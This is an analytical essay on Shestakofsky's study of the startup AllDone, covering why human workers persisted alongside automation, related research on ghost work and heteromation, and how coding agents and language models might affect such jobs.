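Suppose a company creates 10 new tasks a month and takes 10 months to automate each one. People then have 100 tasks at a time. If engineers learn to automate each task in one month, people have 10. But if faster engineering also leads the company to create 100 new tasks a month, the total returns to 100. Constant change therefore guarantees that some human work remains, but the amount depends on how quickly engineers catch up. Shestakofsky makes the related point that large, established companies may automate a larger share of their work because they change direction less often than startups.

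### What persisted at AllDone

Managers at AllDone kept finding new work for people long after the company could afford more engineers. When it needed to recruit programmers, workers in the Philippines collected thousands of résumés from LinkedIn, and phone agents in Salt Lake City picked out the candidates worth a recruiter's time. When managers wanted more reviews on sellers' pages, workers copied them from Yelp and sellers' own websites and created a new buyer account for each one, which made the marketplace look busier than it was.

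The people who had built the remote teams did less well. Managers removed Carol as team leader and sent her to Salt Lake City for a few weeks as "Ambassador of AllDone Love", to pass on her team's culture to its successors. Carter had assured her that she would always have a place at AllDone, but she left with a severance package that included training as a life coach. In her next job, also in customer support, she reported working 12-hour days without overtime pay or benefits. An executive with an MBA replaced Veronica, who had run the Philippine team since its beginning, and she became "director of culture". Carter later eased her out by having the company pay for her own MBA abroad. Both women lost their positions because new managers wanted a more professional organization, not because software replaced them. Shestakofsky's finding that human labor persisted is compatible with the whole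 Las Vegas team losing its jobs.

Engineers also planned to hand some tasks to users, for instance by having sellers choose their own service categories. People would still do this work, but the company would no longer pay for it.

Headcounts give a rough measure of how much AllDone relied on people relative to engineers:

| | Mid-2013 | About two years later | About three years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
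| Philippine workers ÷ engineers | 200 ÷ 8 = 25 | 800 ÷ 50 = 16 | 450 ÷ 100 = 4.5 |
| The same without search-engine writers (estimated) | 150 ÷ 8 = 19 | 200 ÷ 50 = 4 | 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 |

The number of engineers grew 12.5-fold while the Philippine team grew 2.25-fold, so the number of Philippine workers per engineer fell. The fall is smaller when phone agents are counted, from about 26 remote workers per engineer to 7, because the Salt Lake City office grew so large.

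Measuring how much of the work people did would require the hours of human work behind each request, which these ratios don't include. If workers' hours stayed the same and requests more than doubled between 2013 and 2016, each request took less human work by the end, even though the team was larger. It seems likely that requests grew that much, since they had grown fivefold in the year before June 2013.

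### The limits of one successful startup

AllDone was an unusual company to generalize from because it succeeded. Shestakofsky told Au that venture capitalists expect nine out of ten startups they fund to fail, and those that fail no longer employ anyone. AllDone later raised more than $250 million in three further rounds, so it could expand its engineering team and its remote teams at the same time. Growth also hid the effects of automation. The matching team escaped its planned layoffs partly because requests kept rising, and the same software would probably have eliminated more jobs at a company with steady demand. Cheap labor in the Philippines also made it easier to keep people on.

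Shestakofsky doubts that many platforms can survive without investors' support. He points to Uber, which lost $4.5 billion on its operations in 2017 while investors covered an average of 60 percent of the cost of each ride. Human work that depends on such subsidies can disappear even if software doesn't advance.

A study inside one firm also can't count jobs lost elsewhere. Investors admired AllDone as the only startup in its market to sign up large numbers of sellers without a sales force. An observer at AllDone could count the workers who made this possible, but not the salespeople its competitors might no longer need. Shestakofsky's contacts with sellers suggested that AllDone helped newcomers enter local markets, threatened established businesses and pushed down prices. He doesn't measure these effects but calls for research on them.

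### Permanent or transitional work

Before the article appeared, the anthropologist Bonnie Nardi commented on an essay Shestakofsky had written about the study for CASTAC. She called AllDone's labor an example of "heteromation" and worried about the "easy acceptance of low paid jobs". Nardi and Hamid Ekbia, who coined the term, define it in a post for CASTAC (2017) as a division of labor in which people create economic value for companies for little or no money. Their examples include writing online reviews and doing small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies hire anonymous workers by the task. Shestakofsky replied that he shared Nardi's concern, and suggested shorter workweeks or a guaranteed minimum income.

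AllDone fits the term imperfectly. Its workers did tasks similar to those on Mechanical Turk for about the same pay, but they had long-term jobs and managers they knew. Shestakofsky presents these conditions as evidence that companies can organize such work more humanely.

Royer, summarizing the dissertation for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, drew a stronger conclusion, that human workers "will not be replaced" and that rough edges in software will almost always require people. The institute reprinted the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). Royer warns against extrapolating from a single case, but dates most of the observations to 2011, before the fieldwork began, and thinks the startup no longer exists. The startup's name is a pseudonym, so searching for it would give that impression.

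Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri also list "Working Algorithms" among the sources for *Ghost Work*, their book on the hidden work behind AI (Shobunsha, *ghost work bibliography*). Gray had commented on Shestakofsky's project while he was developing it, so the two lines of research were not entirely separate.

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, reached a similar conclusion without citing Shestakofsky. They studied AI companies and online task sites in France, using questionnaire answers from 908 workers, and found people preparing data for AI, checking its output and impersonating it. AllDone's matching workers did two of these jobs. They first stood in for an algorithm, and their recorded choices then supplied the data to train one. Tubaro and colleagues argue that such work is a permanent part of AI production because conditions change and systems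 need new data and new checks. They say this holds only if AI continues to rely on statistical learning, investors keep funding it, and people who merely stand in for software remain cheaper than the software.

More recent research still finds many people doing this work. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, spent eight months among online workers in Bangladesh who helped build and maintain AI systems for low and unreliable pay. Some rented computers in cyber cafés and learned from tutorials in unfamiliar languages. *Introduction to the book* (2026), which opens a collection on digital labor, describes couriers, support staff and customers in Chile doing manual work behind the algorithms of food delivery platforms. Studies like these show that the work exists, but not whether each AI system involves more or less of it than before.

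Vertesi, Goldstein and colleagues argue in *Pre-Automation* (2020) that some of this work is transitional. They cite Shestakofsky's article as evidence that automation projects rely on people, but say that some companies build large workforces while developing the machines to replace them. Amazon applied for its first three delivery-drone patents in spring 2014. It filed 30 more between August and December, while setting up a service in which people carried packages around New York on foot. By early 2015, Uber had hired 50 researchers away from Carnegie Mellon University to work on self-driving cars, while its drivers were building the market those cars would serve.

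Vertesi and colleagues document companies' intentions but do not predict whether the machines will arrive. They limit their argument to certain platforms, and their main cases are delivery and taxi services. Still, much the same sequence occurred with AllDone's matching team. The company hired people because engineers were scarce, then used records of their work to train the software that took it over. Any particular job may therefore be temporary, even if AI companies always need somebody to prepare data or check results.

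### Shestakofsky's later views

Shestakofsky has continued to reject the idea that technology follows a fixed path toward full automation. During the pandemic, he told Omnia that it was "a fallacy" to think AI would proceed in one direction regardless of what people wanted. He expected that as more of life moved online, more people would be needed to explain the technology. In a policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he wrote that computers that could reason exactly as humans do were probably decades away, and that employers would often prefer people because machines were expensive and inflexible.

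In May 2024, a reporter named Au asked Shestakofsky whether AI would completely replace customer support agents. He disagreed and called a fully automated experience a fantasy that technology companies like to spread. He said that sellers depended on AllDone for their livelihoods, and that an automated system would not calm them when the rules changed.

By then his main interest had moved to ownership. In *Behind the Startup*, he argues that venture capitalists push every company they fund to grow very fast because they need a few enormous successes. He gave Au the example of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, whose first investment of $585,000 in Airbnb grew to more than $4 billion. He contrasted this with Up & Go, a worker-owned cleaning platform in New York that pays its workers 95 percent of its income from cleaning jobs. Who owns a company matters more if software lets it earn the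 same revenue with fewer people, because wages then make up a smaller share of what it pays out.

### Testing the reasons for using people

AllDone's shortage of engineering time would be much less severe today. By late 2026, coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs, often finish tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. Suppose one engineer using these agents could build the matching software in four weeks for $12,000, with upkeep and AI fees of $500 a week. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier example of two engineers working for six months. Against a wage bill of $5,300 a week, AllDone would recover the cost in under three weeks instead of 41, and the project would take four weeks of an engineer's time away from other work instead of 52. Bill would also have had little reason to ask people to look up 9,000 sellers on Yelp,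 since coding agents are good at connecting two websites.

Faster coding could still create work for people. If engineers can change prices or matching rules every week, they can upset sellers more often. By Shestakofsky's reasoning, coding agents should reduce the need for people who stand in for unfinished software but give support staff more changes to explain.

Tacit knowledge protects fewer jobs than it did. In the essay for CASTAC, Shestakofsky expected vetting content and standardizing data from different sources to remain expensive to program. Language models can now do both from instructions in plain English. The documents he wrote and "debugged" with team leaders in the Philippines closely resemble the prompts people now write for these models. A model can also recognize a telephone number spelled out in words, the trick that got past AllDone's filters.

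People may still have to check a model's results, which is the permanent checking that Tubaro and colleagues describe. The Philippine team completed more than 10,000 small tasks a day, so a model that was right 99 percent of the time would make about 100 mistakes daily. But checking takes far fewer people than doing the whole job. If workers reviewed one task in 20, they would look at about 500 a day.

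Of AllDone's jobs, search-engine writing looks least likely to persist. AllDone hired writers for the variety in their sentences, which language models can now supply. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), a 100-word description would cost less than a fifth of a cent, compared with the roughly 36 cents AllDone paid its writers. Search companies might respond by penalizing mass-produced text, whether people or models wrote it, but that would not bring back the writers' jobs. Writers made up three-quarters of the Philippine team at its peak, so the jobs that contributed most to its growth are now among the easiest to automate.

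Telephone support is harder to judge, because the agents did several things at once. An AI agent can explain to a seller like Ted what a request is, at any hour and for as long as he likes. But Shestakofsky's case for human agents rests mainly on a different kind of call, such as persuading an angry photographer to accept a much higher bill. Those calls worked partly because the agents could grant refunds and pass complaints to San Francisco, and a company could give an AI agent the same powers. We can't tell from AllDone's records whether sellers would trust an AI agent as much, so finding out would require an experiment.

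The best-known measurements of AI in support work are of tools that assist human agents. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions by text chat. The agents' employer introduced an AI tool that suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. It did so in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not yet have it. Agents with access resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, apparently because the tool passed on the best agents' habits. Customers also became more polite.

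The tool complements workers in the way Shestakofsky describes, but it also reduces the labor needed for each customer. At 15 percent higher productivity, a company can handle the same number of issues with about 13 percent fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15). Employment then falls unless the number of issues grows or the company decides to offer more help. The tool also predates today's AI agents, which can handle whole conversations, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether AI replaces workers.

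An employer that needs fewer hours of work can hire fewer people instead of laying anyone off, and jobs lost this way are almost invisible from inside a growing company. Shestakofsky saw that the matching team's planned layoffs never happened, but he couldn't observe other employers' decisions not to hire people.
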